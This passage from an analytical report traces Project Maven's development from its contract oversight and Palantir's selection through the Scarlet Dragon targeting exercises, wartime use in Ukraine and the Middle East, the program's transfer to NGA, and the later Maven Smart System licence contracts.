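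The evaluators found that the monitoring was sound and complied with procurement rules. An Army Research Laboratory official and Maven's chief, who was the technical monitor for every award, met the contractors weekly to review progress and planned spending. Maven's staff were in daily contact with the contractors and inspected the algorithms at each round of testing and fielding. The laboratory official said the monitoring took the chief considerable time because few people in the department understood AI development well enough to oversee it.

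DoD OIG also recorded that developers worked in six-month cycles, each producing a better algorithm. That is much slower than the one-day retraining Floyd described in 2018. The two figures probably refer to different things, since correcting a fielded model with a few new frames takes far less work than building and testing a new version.

The evaluators' one criticism was that Maven had not written its methods down. The team had invented its own measures and reports because the Pentagon's existing practices had none suited to AI. The knowledge was therefore in the heads of a small staff, shortly before the department was due to hand the project to a new owner. The evaluators made two recommendations:

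- Maven's chief should put the methods in writing. The team supplied a standard operating procedure, a description of roles and an acquisition guide, and the Inspector General closed this recommendation before publishing the evaluation.
- The assistant secretary of defense for acquisition should review the methods and decide whether to add them to Pentagon policy, use them in other programs or teach them in training courses.

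The acquisition office agreed to the review in November 2021 but replied that many of the methods already matched its Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for buying software through short development cycles and frequent releases. Defense One's *Project Maven Shows Need for Better Acquisition Policies, DOD Watchdog Finds* reported that Christopher O'Donnell, then the acting assistant secretary, suggested the pathway as a model for documenting such work. The Inspector General said the recommendation would remain open until the acquisition office supplied the results of its review.

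It is still officially open, nearly five years after the evaluation. Other programs may have copied Maven informally, and the pathway encourages some of the same habits, but there is no sign that the Pentagon ever formally decided whether the methods behind one of its fastest AI programs should become normal practice. Maven's speed up to 2020 is therefore weak evidence of how fast the whole department could adopt AI. It came from a few people who knew how to use unusual contracts, and the department did not automatically learn to do the same.

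The evaluation was also narrow. The Inspector General's staff checked how officials supervised the contractors after the awards, but did not assess whether the algorithms worked well or whether Maven had chosen its suppliers fairly. Cukor faced questions about the fairness of those choices for years.

### The contest for the interface

With Google leaving, Cukor still needed someone to build his map, and he turned to Palantir. A more junior Marine had introduced him to the company in 2009, when it was developing software to combine data from many sources. In 2011 Cukor helped bring the software to Afghanistan, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks, Kraus writes. Intelligence staff used it to track information on roadside bombs, including fingerprints and weather patterns. It once showed that US forces had raided the same location at least 20 times.

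The software used in Somalia in 2011 involved no AI, but it solved a problem that users already had, and they took it up in weeks. Maven's first algorithms were more advanced, yet the operators unplugged them. This history must have made Palantir an obvious candidate to Cukor. It also explains why others doubted that he could judge the company impartially.

Palantir was in a weak position at the Pentagon in 2018. It had sued the Army in 2016 to get access to a contract, and many officials thought it arrogant. With the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan apparently winding down, some people in the department told Manson that the company was on its way out.

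Cukor still had to persuade Palantir. He telephoned Akash Jain, one of the company's early engineers, and flew out to present his plan for a map that showed each object as a white dot with coordinates. A user could click on a dot and eventually match the target to a weapon. Palantir saw itself as a data-analysis company and did not want to make what Manson calls "pretty user interfaces". It was also sceptical of AI. Manson told Fresh Air, an American radio programme, in March 2026 that Jain credited Cukor with changing his mind about AI.

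Palantir then spent six months building a pilot in competition with other companies. Kraus also mentions Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the military, among the organisations that worked with Cukor on a display platform. Some competitors dropped out, and Palantir's prototype gradually won and became the Maven Smart System. Palantir began as one of ECS's subcontractors and later received its own contract, which put it on an equal footing with ECS as the main supplier of the interface and the software for managing each step of a strike.

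### The allegation of favouritism

Some people involved said that Cukor had given Palantir special treatment. Manson told Hendrix that this was hard to assess years later, but she established that Cukor had always expected Palantir to win because he thought it was the best. She also found that he spent hours at the company on Friday nights, and that colleagues working with him kept missing their trains home. He advised Palantir's executives to appear less arrogant. Jain then went round the Pentagon on what he called a listening tour and others called an apology tour.

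Cukor strongly denies favouring Palantir, and Manson understands that no investigation upheld the accusation. When Cukor left the military, he took a job at the bank J.P. Morgan rather than joining Palantir, as some other officers have. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, defended him in a March 2026 Fox News article, calling him the victim of "bureaucratic investigations" that damaged his career. Palantir gained more than any other company from Cukor's decisions, so Sankar's support does little to settle whether Cukor favoured it.

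The known facts fit either view. An official who has used a product in war may have good reason to expect it to win, and long evenings with a supplier are normal when the two are building software together. But rivals had reason to doubt that they were competing on equal terms if the official in charge already had a favourite and was coaching it on how to win over the department.

Maven's way of buying software also made it harder to establish why Palantir won. A company that loses a government contract can usually protest to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, and officials must then justify their choice. It generally cannot protest when a private integrator chooses another subcontractor. Maven saved months by avoiding a formal competition, but it gave up the process that might have produced a public record of the reasons.

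Palantir also had a financial advantage that didn't depend on favouritism. Manson was told that the company made little money from Maven at first but gained a stronger foothold in the Pentagon. A company with other income could accept those terms, while a smaller competitor might have had to drop out even if its prototype was better.

Choosing Palantir gave Maven a working platform quickly. Cukor made his pitch in 2018, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020.

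## 2020 to 2024: How an Army corps turned Maven into a targeting system

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, began testing MSS in 2020. It commands the 82nd Airborne and several other divisions, and sends troops to crises at short notice. Its artillery staff turned Maven, which had started as a tool for intelligence analysts, into a targeting system.

### Why Maven moved to the artillery

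The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven, an obvious choice for a project about watching drone video. But Cukor had been writing since before he came to the Pentagon about how to connect intelligence with operations, the part of a military staff that directs the fighting. According to Probasco, he found two officers in the corps who shared this interest. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan coordinated its fire support, which means artillery, missiles and air strikes. General Michael Kurilla commanded the corps and, according to MeriTalk (2024), told his staff in 2020 to make it the Army's first "AI-enabled corps".

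Artillery staff had more to gain from speed than analysts did, because they need a target's position before the target moves. Yet they had no easy access to images from military or commercial satellites. Breaking Defense's *Army, NRO Pioneer Direct Sat Imagery Downlink In ‘Scarlet Dragon’* reported in October 2021 that the Army had complained for years about how slowly the spy agencies passed such material on. Once staff received a target's position, they still had to seek permission and match a weapon to the target by hand.

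Artillery also let a commander check Maven's results by seeing whether a rocket hit its target and how long it took. Kurilla judged Cukor and O'Callaghan by how efficient targeting became, not by whether they delivered software features on schedule, so they could drop an idea that wasn't working without appearing to fall behind.

The change caused friction between the two communities, which had different needs and procedures and were competing for the same money. Maven belonged to the Pentagon's intelligence office, and intelligence officials had planned to spend its funds on analysis. Work for the corps's artillery took money from those plans. Probasco's interviewees described the tension but gave no sums, so it is unclear how much money the analysts lost.

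Many artillery soldiers were not convinced either. "This s--- don't work," one of them said of the early software.

### A Scarlet Dragon exercise from start to finish

The corps developed MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Manson described an early one in a February 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek article, the opening of which appears on OODA Loop, a security consultancy's website. On a summer evening in 2020, an AI program scanned satellite images of Fort Bragg and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the target. The system then sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, which destroyed the tank. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had found and identified.

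Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gives a slightly different version, in which the first exercise was in late 2020, the tank was inflatable, and a Marine unit fired the missile. The two versions may describe separate shots, or the same shot remembered differently. Breaking Defense dates the start of the series to September 2020, which fits either account. That was nearly three and a half years after Work signed the founding memo.

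Maven had trained its first algorithms on drone video, so it needed new ones to search satellite images. Kraus writes that the team began training models on satellite photographs in 2020, partly because an enemy can shoot down or jam a drone more easily than a satellite.

Each exercise starts with simulations and builds up to live fire. Satellites first photograph a large area, which in October 2021 covered 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia, according to Army Times' *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*. That month the corps also tested receiving images from the commercial satellite companies Maxar and BlackSky directly at Army terminals. Colonel Molly Solsbury, the corps's chief data officer, said sensing tended to be the slowest part of the process.

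The algorithms mark possible targets, and analysts check them. Staff then work out the exact locations, remove any targets they could not lawfully strike, rank the rest, assign each to a unit that can hit it, and seek approval.

The unit that fires may belong to another service. *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality* (Fuentes, 2023), written for the Army, describes how Army staff in the early 2023 exercise found targets with the software and sent them to Air Force controllers, who passed them to aircraft. The October 2021 exercise ended with two guided bombs dropped on a range. After a strike, analysts assess the damage.

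In August 2024, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said the "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, in the first exercise and now took less than one minute. The improvement is probably real, but its size depends on the starting point. The 743 minutes came from the corps's first attempt with an unfinished system, and nobody has published the time an experienced staff would have needed with the old methods. Young Bang, an Army acquisition official, said only that comparable work had taken days and sometimes weeks. Cogbill also did not specify which steps the times cover. A pass of under a minute almost certainly does not include taking the satellite picture, and it may not include the decision to strike.

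Probasco reports that Army leaders want to go much faster and hope MSS will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough to look at an image but not to investigate an ambiguous one. The corps had not announced reaching this goal when Probasco wrote.

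### The 90-day cycle

The corps and its suppliers followed DevSecOps (development, security and operations), a practice in which the people who write, secure and use software work together in short, repeated cycles. In each cycle of about 90 days, O'Callaghan set a goal, companies built something to meet it, and soldiers tried the result in an exercise. What they learned shaped the next goal.

The contracts set no fixed requirements, so the corps could change its aims after each exercise. In June 2021, for example, it found that it had trained too little with radar satellites, which can image the ground at night and through cloud, and had not practised with slow or overloaded communications. Both became priorities for the October exercise. The corps could also change its own procedures during the same cycle, so the software did not have to fit a fixed way of working.

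Testing also had to be continuous, because an algorithm's old test scores no longer apply once a developer retrains it. MORSE, Maven's independent tester, therefore worked throughout the cycle, but it has not published its results.

Companies also sent engineers to sit with the soldiers. Probasco's team watched several of these engineers teach soldiers and marines to use the system and note which features helped and which annoyed people. Palantir's engineers went with the corps on several deployments abroad. They told Probasco that seeing firsthand when a screen did not match the way the staff worked let them improve the system faster.

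The big exercises did not always keep to the 90-day schedule. DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023) gives the interval as 90 to 120 days, but the corps held its fourth exercise in October 2021 and its sixth in January and February 2023, an average gap of nearly eight months. The war in Ukraine was probably part of the reason, since the corps was sent to Europe in February 2022. The corps had completed at least ten exercises by August 2024. Smaller events filled some of the gaps, including a development exercise that Probasco's team attended in June 2023, so the software may have kept to its cycle despite the delays.

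By the sixth exercise, units from every service were taking part in several states. Kurilla had left to lead Central Command, which became the first combatant command to be the main participant. General Christopher Donahue, his successor at the corps, said they had exceeded expectations on 70% of their aims and had "either met the mark" or failed on the other 30%, and he was content with that. O'Callaghan admitted that some parts had failed and argued that an exercise without failures would have been too easy.

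Donahue's figures don't give the exact share that failed, which could be anything up to 30%. The event was classified, and DefenseScoop's reporter could not see the technology or the scenarios. Almost all the praise in the article comes from officials who organised the exercise or took part.

### What Probasco's case study found

Probasco's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the best public account of how the corps did this. The team conducted interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and checked contract records. The study grew out of an agreement with the corps, which supplied MSS data and let the researchers attend its training, and with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, whose staff contributed substantially. The laboratory had worked with Cukor on a display for Maven in 2018. These partnerships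 gave Probasco unusual access, but the corps and the laboratory both had a stake in the project's reputation.

According to the study, however, some of the companies worked unpaid or at a loss. Nearly a quarter of the companies were less than ten years old. Several officials thought that companies had delivered more than the government paid for, but some suppliers still felt that government staff looked down on them as "dirty contractors".

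If so, part of Maven's speed came from private money that does not appear in the contract figures. A company may spend its own money once to gain a foothold or because its engineers care about the problem, but it is less likely to do so for every new military project. One person told Probasco that industry was already suffering from "experiment/proof of concept fatigue".

Probasco draws several lessons. The Pentagon should develop leaders who understand operations, technology and purchasing, as Cukor and O'Callaghan did. Senior officials should protect such people when they upset established offices. Contracts should allow a project to change direction, engineers should work beside users, and companies need evidence that funding will last. Probasco also recommends a shared store of approved software, so that one unit's solution can reach another with the same problem.

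Most of this advice is sensible, and Probasco notes that earlier studies of rapid military projects reached similar conclusions. But the study covers only one project, which succeeded. It doesn't compare that project with units that failed despite having good leaders and flexible contracts, so it can't show which of these factors mattered most.

Some of the conditions are also hard to reproduce. A few engineers can sit beside the staff of one corps, but not beside the staff of every unit that has since received MSS. Few officers have O'Callaghan's combination of skills, and few units deploy as often as the 18th Airborne. The corps's experience is better evidence of how fast a favoured unit can develop a tool than of how fast an ordinary unit can learn to use it.

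### Did 20 people really match 2,000?

In the study's best-known result, about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco writes that many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. CSIS repeated the comparison in 2026 as the most striking public measure of what MSS can do, and dated it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

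Probasco does not specify what was equal. It could be the number of targets handled in a day, the time needed for each, or the share hit, and the study gives no figures for either group. Army Times wrote that the 20 soldiers managed "the same workload", which goes further than what Probasco wrote.

The figure of 2,000 is also doubtful. In 2003 the cell for urgent targets was one part of the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which ran the air war, and it worked with the centre's other planners before each strike, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*. The Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary from the end of the invasion, counts 1,966 people in the entire centre on 21 March 2003. The comparison probably uses the whole centre's staff, because that total is so close to 2,000 and a cell that large would have left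 no one to do the centre's other work, but nobody has confirmed this.

Coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties in the 30 days that the summary covers, but these included thousands of refuelling and cargo flights. They flew 156 missions against urgent targets, which the Air Force defined as leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and another 686 against other mobile or important targets that planners handled with the same tools. The total was 842 missions, or about 28 a day. If this is the performance that the corps matched, 20 people with good software might manage it for a while even without AI.

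Counting only the members of the 2003 cell would be unfair in the other direction, because they depended on colleagues elsewhere in the centre. But the corps's 20 people also had help from companies that built and adjusted the algorithms, engineers who sat nearby, and other units that operated the satellites and aircraft. A fair comparison would have to use the same rule for both groups when deciding whom to count.

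The corps achieved its result in exercises on military ranges, where no enemy was trying to hide the targets or attack the people looking for them. A mistaken detection on a range wastes time, but in Iraq it could lead to civilian deaths. The corps's staff had also practised the same process repeatedly, whereas only about 43% of the people in the 2003 centre had received formal training for work there.

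Matching the 2003 cell's speed also would not prove that the corps chose its targets well. Of the 156 urgent missions, 102 were against suspected weapons of mass destruction, and investigators later found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq.

Much of the saving in staff could have come from ordinary software. MSS put information on one map and sent requests electronically, and neither requires AI. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, Cukor said that before such systems people spent 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If that were literally true, software that did all the collecting would let one person do the work of about 33, even without AI to identify targets. The percentages were only Cukor's impression, but they illustrate how much of a hundredfold saving could come from joining up databases.

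The corps could separate the effects by giving the same staff similar targets with the detection algorithms on and then off, but it has not published such a test. The comparison is therefore evidence that a small team with MSS can handle urgent strikes quickly in an exercise, but poor evidence for how many staff AI could replace in a war.

### Accuracy in 2024, and why soldiers switched algorithms off

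Manson's Bloomberg article also gave accuracy figures, which other outlets repeated. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow, according to a report on the news platform Nordot. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 84% and 60% but applies them to objects in general. It adds that Maven's training images came mostly from deserts and that its accuracy fell in other places. Maven had shown the same weakness in Somalia.

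Neither summary explains how the testers defined a correct identification. It is also unclear how well soldiers did in snow, so the gap between them and the software in those conditions could be larger or smaller than the overall gap.

Even so, a detector that is worse than a soldier can be useful if there is too much imagery for soldiers to search. Suppose that the percentages are shares of tanks found, and that 100 tanks are spread evenly over a large area. Analysts who checked every image would find 84 and Maven would find 60, but analysts with time to check only half the images would find 42. They would have to search about 71% of the area to match Maven, or about 36% in snow if the snow did not affect them. For an area of 7,200 square kilometres, the software may well be the better choice. It adds much less on a single image that a soldier is already studying.

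An analyst who checks only Maven's boxes can discard the false ones but won't see the 40 tanks it missed. The most useful figure would therefore be the accuracy of soldiers and software together, but neither summary includes it.

CSIS wrote in 2026 that MSS had improved dramatically since the corps's tests, but it gave no new accuracy figure. None appears to be public, which is unsurprising because the Pentagon's 2018 secrecy order covers performance metrics. The 2024 figures are now too old to describe the current system.

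Soldiers in the corps could tell when an algorithm got worse, even without a published figure. They told Probasco that performance dropped once when the weather changed. The algorithm still worked, but they reported the problem to the developers, who quickly improved it for different conditions. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling, because false boxes take time to dismiss.

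Probasco considers this doubt healthier than the soldiers' first reaction because it came from experience with the system. Unlike the operators in Somalia, who had only the detections, MSS users could choose which algorithms to run, and the map and the tools for passing targets were useful even without the algorithms.

That made the platform much easier to adopt than the algorithms alone, since one bad detector no longer drove people away. It also makes it harder to measure AI adoption by MSS use, because a soldier who uses the map with every detector switched off still counts as a Maven user.

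## 2022 to 2024: War use and the division of the program between agencies

The 18th Airborne Corps began using MSS in a war about a year and a half after its first Scarlet Dragon exercise. In February 2022, as Russia massed troops on Ukraine's borders, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered more than 300 people from the corps's headquarters to Wiesbaden, Germany, with Donahue in command. According to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), an Army War College study of US intelligence sharing, the corps did not fight, but within about three months it was regularly telling the Ukrainian army where to find Russian forces.

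### Three months from arrival to regular use

The detection algorithms failed almost at once. They had been trained on imagery of Afghanistan and the deserts of the Middle East and could not recognise tanks in snow, Manson said in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). The team gathered new satellite images of Russian tanks and other equipment and sent them to the United States to retrain the algorithms, which then became much better at spotting tanks.

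Manson did not say how much the detector improved. The 30% accuracy in snow that she reported in February 2024 could date from before or after this retraining. The snow also melted that spring, which would have made detection easier even without retraining.

Legal limits slowed the work too. In the first weeks of the war, government lawyers restricted the intelligence that Ukraine could use to target Russian forces, because the Biden administration did not want to give Russia grounds to call the US a party to the war. Officials relaxed the rules in early March and again in April, when they allowed Ukraine to use US intelligence against Russian forces in occupied Donbas and Crimea. The corps's task force tried a new procedure in May, first with a single stationary target and then with several targets in one battle. By that month, Kraus writes, the corps was frequently passing positions to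 Ukraine.

Better software explains only part of the three months, because until April the corps could not have passed on targeting data for Donbas even with perfect detectors.

### What the corps passed on and who decided to fire

The corps called each item a "point of interest". According to Kraus, it often included a location, an elevation and the time of the observation. Jones adds that the Americans gave each one a priority level and did not reveal how they had found it. Calling it a point of interest rather than a target was a way of keeping the US formally out of the fighting. In US practice, something becomes a target only after a set process, which includes a legal decision to strike it. Manson told The Verge that the corps gave Ukraine everything just short of a target.

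Accounts differ on how exact the locations were. Kraus calls them slightly imprecise, but Deccan Herald's *Key takeaways from United States secret military partnership with Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, refers to "precise targeting information". Both may be right if the positions were accurate enough to shoot at but did not meet the stricter standard the US sets for its own strikes.

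Ukraine decided whether to fire. The US kept some control by withholding information, including the whereabouts of the most senior Russian leaders and anything that would help Ukraine attack targets inside Russia. It had much less control over how Ukraine used the information it did share. In mid-April 2022, US naval officers on a routine call identified a ship as the Moskva, Russia's Black Sea flagship. Ukraine sank it soon afterwards without telling them of its plan. Jones writes that American officials were angry and close to panic, and that the Pentagon stressed that battlefield decisions were Ukraine's.

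American influence grew after the US supplied HIMARS launchers. The task force reviewed Ukraine's target lists, advised on where to put the launchers and suggested when to strike. Jones concludes that the US had become part of the Ukrainian "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Ukraine still gave the order, but in some cases the Americans had both found the target and advised on the strike.

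On some days the corps shared 70 points of interest with Maven's help, and on its busiest day in 2022 it shared 267, an average of about 11 an hour. That is well short of the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders hoped for, although their goal also counted targets that staff dismissed. These figures don't show how many of the points Ukraine fired at, or how often the corps had identified the object correctly.

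The computing was cheap by military standards. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, puts the cloud bill at $1 million a month. If the corps had sent 70 points every day, the computing would have cost about $480 per point, excluding satellites, staff and software.

The 267 also did not come from AI detections alone. The CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies supported the effort in Wiesbaden, and US and allied aircraft collected signals from the edges of Ukrainian airspace. Staff used MSS to combine different kinds of information. According to Hendrix's interview with Manson, it took in social media posts of missile explosions and analysed local opinion for signs that people were losing the will to fight. This helped the US judge where its support would do most good. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that a headquarters relied on MSS in a war, but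 weaker evidence of what computer vision achieved by itself.

### The 2024 strikes in the Middle East

In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, confirmed that Maven had helped find targets for the US's own air strikes. In Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Moore said the algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes on 2 February. The Pentagon said US aircraft had struck seven facilities in Iraq and Syria in response to an attack in Jordan that killed three American service members. The software had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, where the Houthi militia was attacking commercial ships. Central Command said it had destroyed several of these launchers and vessels during the month.

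Moore said that Maven's AI helped find possible targets but did not verify them or fire weapons at them, and that a person checked the result of every step involving AI.

"Narrow down" could mean anything from drawing up the first list of targets to checking buildings that analysts already knew about. Moore did not say how many of the targets the algorithms found first. Analysts may well have already known the locations of fixed sites such as operations centres and drone stores. The software probably mattered more for rocket launchers, which crews can move and hide.

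Moore also said it "tends to be pretty obvious when something is off", but that can only describe the errors people noticed. Airwars, which investigates civilian harm in war, reports that the Iraqi government condemned the 2 February strikes and said they had hit Iraqi security forces and civilian sites. There is no public evidence of whether an algorithm suggested any of those places.

### Whether war was the turning point

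Kraus writes that Ukraine was arguably Maven's breakthrough and that the system spread throughout the US military from then on. *Point, click, destroy* also treats the invasion as pivotal. Manson, however, told Hendrix that Ukraine was one of "multiple turning points", along with the rise of language models and the later return of former Maven staff to the Pentagon. In her view, the system still wasn't good enough in Ukraine, but its supporters could now argue inside the Pentagon that it was very helpful.

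War alone can't explain why Maven spread across the military after 2022 in the way Kraus describes. US forces had used it in wars since its first year, and it hadn't spread that way. After the failure in Somalia and the expansion in Afghanistan, they used it in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, and in the 2020 drone strike on the Iranian general Qassem Suleimani, according to *Point, click, destroy*. In 2021 it estimated the size of the crowds at Kabul's airfield.

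By the time of the invasion, the corps had a platform that artillery staff could use, whereas earlier users had mostly had boxes marking detected objects on someone else's screen. The targets had also changed, from a few militants on foot to the Russian army's large numbers of tanks and other vehicles, which are much easier to find in satellite images.

Better technology was not enough either. Soldiers had been finding targets with MSS since 2020, but mainly in exercises.

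Central Command offers the best test of the claim, because its need for the software changed at a different time from the software itself. US forces in the Middle East had tested the algorithms in exercises for about a year before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. "October 7th everything changed," Moore told Bloomberg News, and forces began using Maven in operations. Moore did not mention any technical advance that autumn. The command suddenly had many more targets to look for, especially rocket launchers, and already had a tool for finding them.

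However, Moore said the year of exercises had made the change "pretty seamless", so a command without that practice might have needed much longer. Central Command was also more willing than most because Kurilla now led it.

In late 2023, Central Command also tested an AI system that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon for each target. Moore said that such systems "frequently fell short" of humans, so the command left those choices to its staff even during the war, when it was busier than it had been for years.

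War was therefore the turning point for demand, but only for tools that already worked reasonably well and that people had practised with. It cut the last step, from exercises to operations, to a few weeks or months. It did not shorten the years of development before that, although the fighting in Ukraine produced the images that developers needed to improve the algorithms. Detectors have to distinguish wrecks from working tanks so that crews don't keep firing at wrecks, and Mark Munsell of NGA said in 2023 that the agency was training its models on imagery of destroyed equipment from Ukraine.

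Demand also rose among senior officers, but the evidence for this comes mostly from people in charge of the program. DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate ‘Maven’ AI capabilities into workflows* (2023) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who became director of NGA in 2022, describing three-star commanders as "really excited participants" in Maven's growth. Whitworth would not give an example of its use, saying the details were too sensitive. Kraus writes that the officer who took over the agency that year, evidently Whitworth, had been a pointed sceptic of Maven and was fully convinced within a few years. Maven's use in Ukraine may explain the change, but Whitworth had also become responsible for much of the program and so had a reason to favor it.

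No user counts from 2021 to 2023 appear to be public, so it isn't possible to check whether use jumped after the invasion or was already growing.

### The decision to divide the program

While the corps in Wiesbaden tried to get its algorithms to work, the Pentagon was preparing to break up the office that had produced them. Cukor had stopped running the project in late 2021. At the end of March 2022, the White House sent Congress a budget request that moved Maven's geospatial work, the analysis of images and video tied to places on the ground, to NGA.

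Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, then NGA's director, announced the move in April. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022) reports that the agency would take over the labelled data, the algorithms, the testing and "the platform". NGA already had its own computer-vision effort, which Sharp wanted to combine with Maven. The agency also employed imagery analysts who could label images and judge whether the software was right.

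Everything else went to the then-new CDAO. According to CSIS, it paid for the MSS licences and managed the platform's text functions. Sharp evidently did not count paying for MSS as part of the "platform". The Pentagon's intelligence office kept broad oversight.

Dividing the program by subject made sense, but it split a product that soldiers used as a whole. If an artillery officer in Wiesbaden complained about a false detection on the map, NGA would now be responsible for the model and the CDAO for the map's licence. Cukor and O'Callaghan had been able to deal with both in the same 90-day cycle.

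Officials had already seen the danger of moving Maven when the Pentagon planned an earlier transfer between its own offices and advertised for consultants to help. Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD* quotes the notice, which called Maven a "startup-like program" and warned against "losing the elements that made it successful". In 2022 Munsell promised no pause in getting tools to users.

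### What the transfer delayed

The late federal budget held up the handover, which should have begun with the new fiscal year on 1 October 2022. Agencies were operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps them on the previous year's spending plans. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components slated to take over Project Maven are engaging ‘frequently’* (2022), Margie Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy chief, said that only this was holding up the transfer and that the teams were ready. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) dates NGA's takeover to December 2022, while the agency's website dates it to January 2023. The delay was therefore two or three months.

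The transfer does not seem to have disrupted the work in Ukraine. The corps set its record of 267 points in 2022, when the transfer was pending or only just complete, and none of the accounts of Wiesbaden mention an interruption.

NGA's own contracts took longer. In November 2023, 19 months after Sharp's announcement, Martin, the head of its Maven office, said the staff were "just now starting to get our feet under us", Breaking Defense reported. The agency had yet to award the big contracts for labelling and computing infrastructure, and expected to invite bids for the labelling in the second quarter of 2024. The wait could plausibly have slowed retraining of the models, but nobody has shown that it did. Earlier suppliers may have kept working in the meantime, and Whitworth told Defense Daily that the number of detections was rising "precipitously".

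The agency was also slow to formalise how it ran the program. A notice to potential suppliers, carried in Intelligence Community News' *NGA releases Maven RFP*, states that the combatant commands would supply the requirements and set priorities together. But when the inspectors general of NGA and the Pentagon evaluated the transfer in February 2026, they found no formal process for prioritising, standardising or sustaining Maven's AI capabilities. They recommended a documented process with milestones and a way to handle requests from users. They otherwise credited NGA with "significant progress" in integrating and fielding Maven. Their full report is classified, so outsiders can't see what they counted as progress.

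The original team had not written down its methods either, but informal methods suited a small office whose staff talked to users every day. They are riskier in an agency of 14,500 people that must choose among requests from several commands.

### A program of record for the models but not the platform

NGA's part of Maven became a program of record, giving it permanent status, on 7 November 2023, about 20 months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This met the autumn deadline that officials had given in May. The agency had first spent nine months writing requirements and getting approvals, which it described as more than two years' worth of work. Because several armed services would use the software, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers, had to confirm that the requirements met their shared needs. NGA could then use the Software Acquisition Pathway, which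 Pentagon officials had compared with Maven's own methods.

MSS did not get the same status, most likely because NGA's requirements were for geospatial AI, which covered the models but not a platform that also handled text, weapons and the positions of friendly forces. The CDAO was paying for licences for Palantir's software and could keep doing so without the same approvals. Commands could therefore start using MSS quickly, but they had less assurance of funding in later years.

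The less secure product was the one users saw. In a talk reported by NGA, Whitworth acknowledged how much the models depended on it, saying that NGA Maven had "made its mark" in combination with "a graphical user interface that is very agile", presumably MSS.

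## 2024 to 2026: Licences, user numbers and training

At the start of 2024, most people who used MSS had started using it during an exercise or a war. Over the next two and a half years, the Pentagon expanded its use by buying fixed-term licences for Palantir's software. Defense One reported that Stanley preferred this to owning the software because the department did not have to worry about development and could keep changing the product during the licence period.

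### The purchases

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract for MSS worth up to $480 million. Until then, a limited number of operators had been experimenting with a prototype. Albon reported that the contract would make MSS available to thousands of people at five combatant commands (Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation) and on the Joint Staff. Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defense growth, expected the users to range from analysts on remote island chains to leaders at the Pentagon.

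The Army solicited and received only one bid for this award, Palantir's, according to AFCEA's *Army Contracts Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the award as a "Production Follow-On Contract", which suggests that the Army saw it as a continuation of the prototype work. Palantir had won that work against other companies years earlier. A new competition would probably have kept the commands waiting, because any rival would have had to match software that Palantir had been building since 2018.

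In September 2024 the Army awarded Palantir another five-year contract, worth $99.8 million. Defense Daily reported that it covered user licences, support and hardware. Akash Jain, the engineer Cukor had talked into the project, was by then president of Palantir's US government business. He said the contract would give every military department access to Maven, according to GovConWire. But each service still had to decide who would get accounts and on which networks.

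NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase was one of the fastest in NATO's history, taking six months from the first outline of the requirement, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by NCIA, the agency that buys NATO's information technology. NATO saved time by buying from Palantir without a competition. The software was also already in use in nine member countries, Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*.

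On 20 May 2025 the Pentagon added $795 million to the ceiling of the 2024 contract, an increase listed in ClearanceJobs' *Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. That brought the maximum to $1.275 billion. An Army official said at the time that "No acquisition decisions have been made," although many later accounts treat this as a billion-dollar purchase. The official explained in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* that having the contract ready would shorten the wait for licences when units asked for them.

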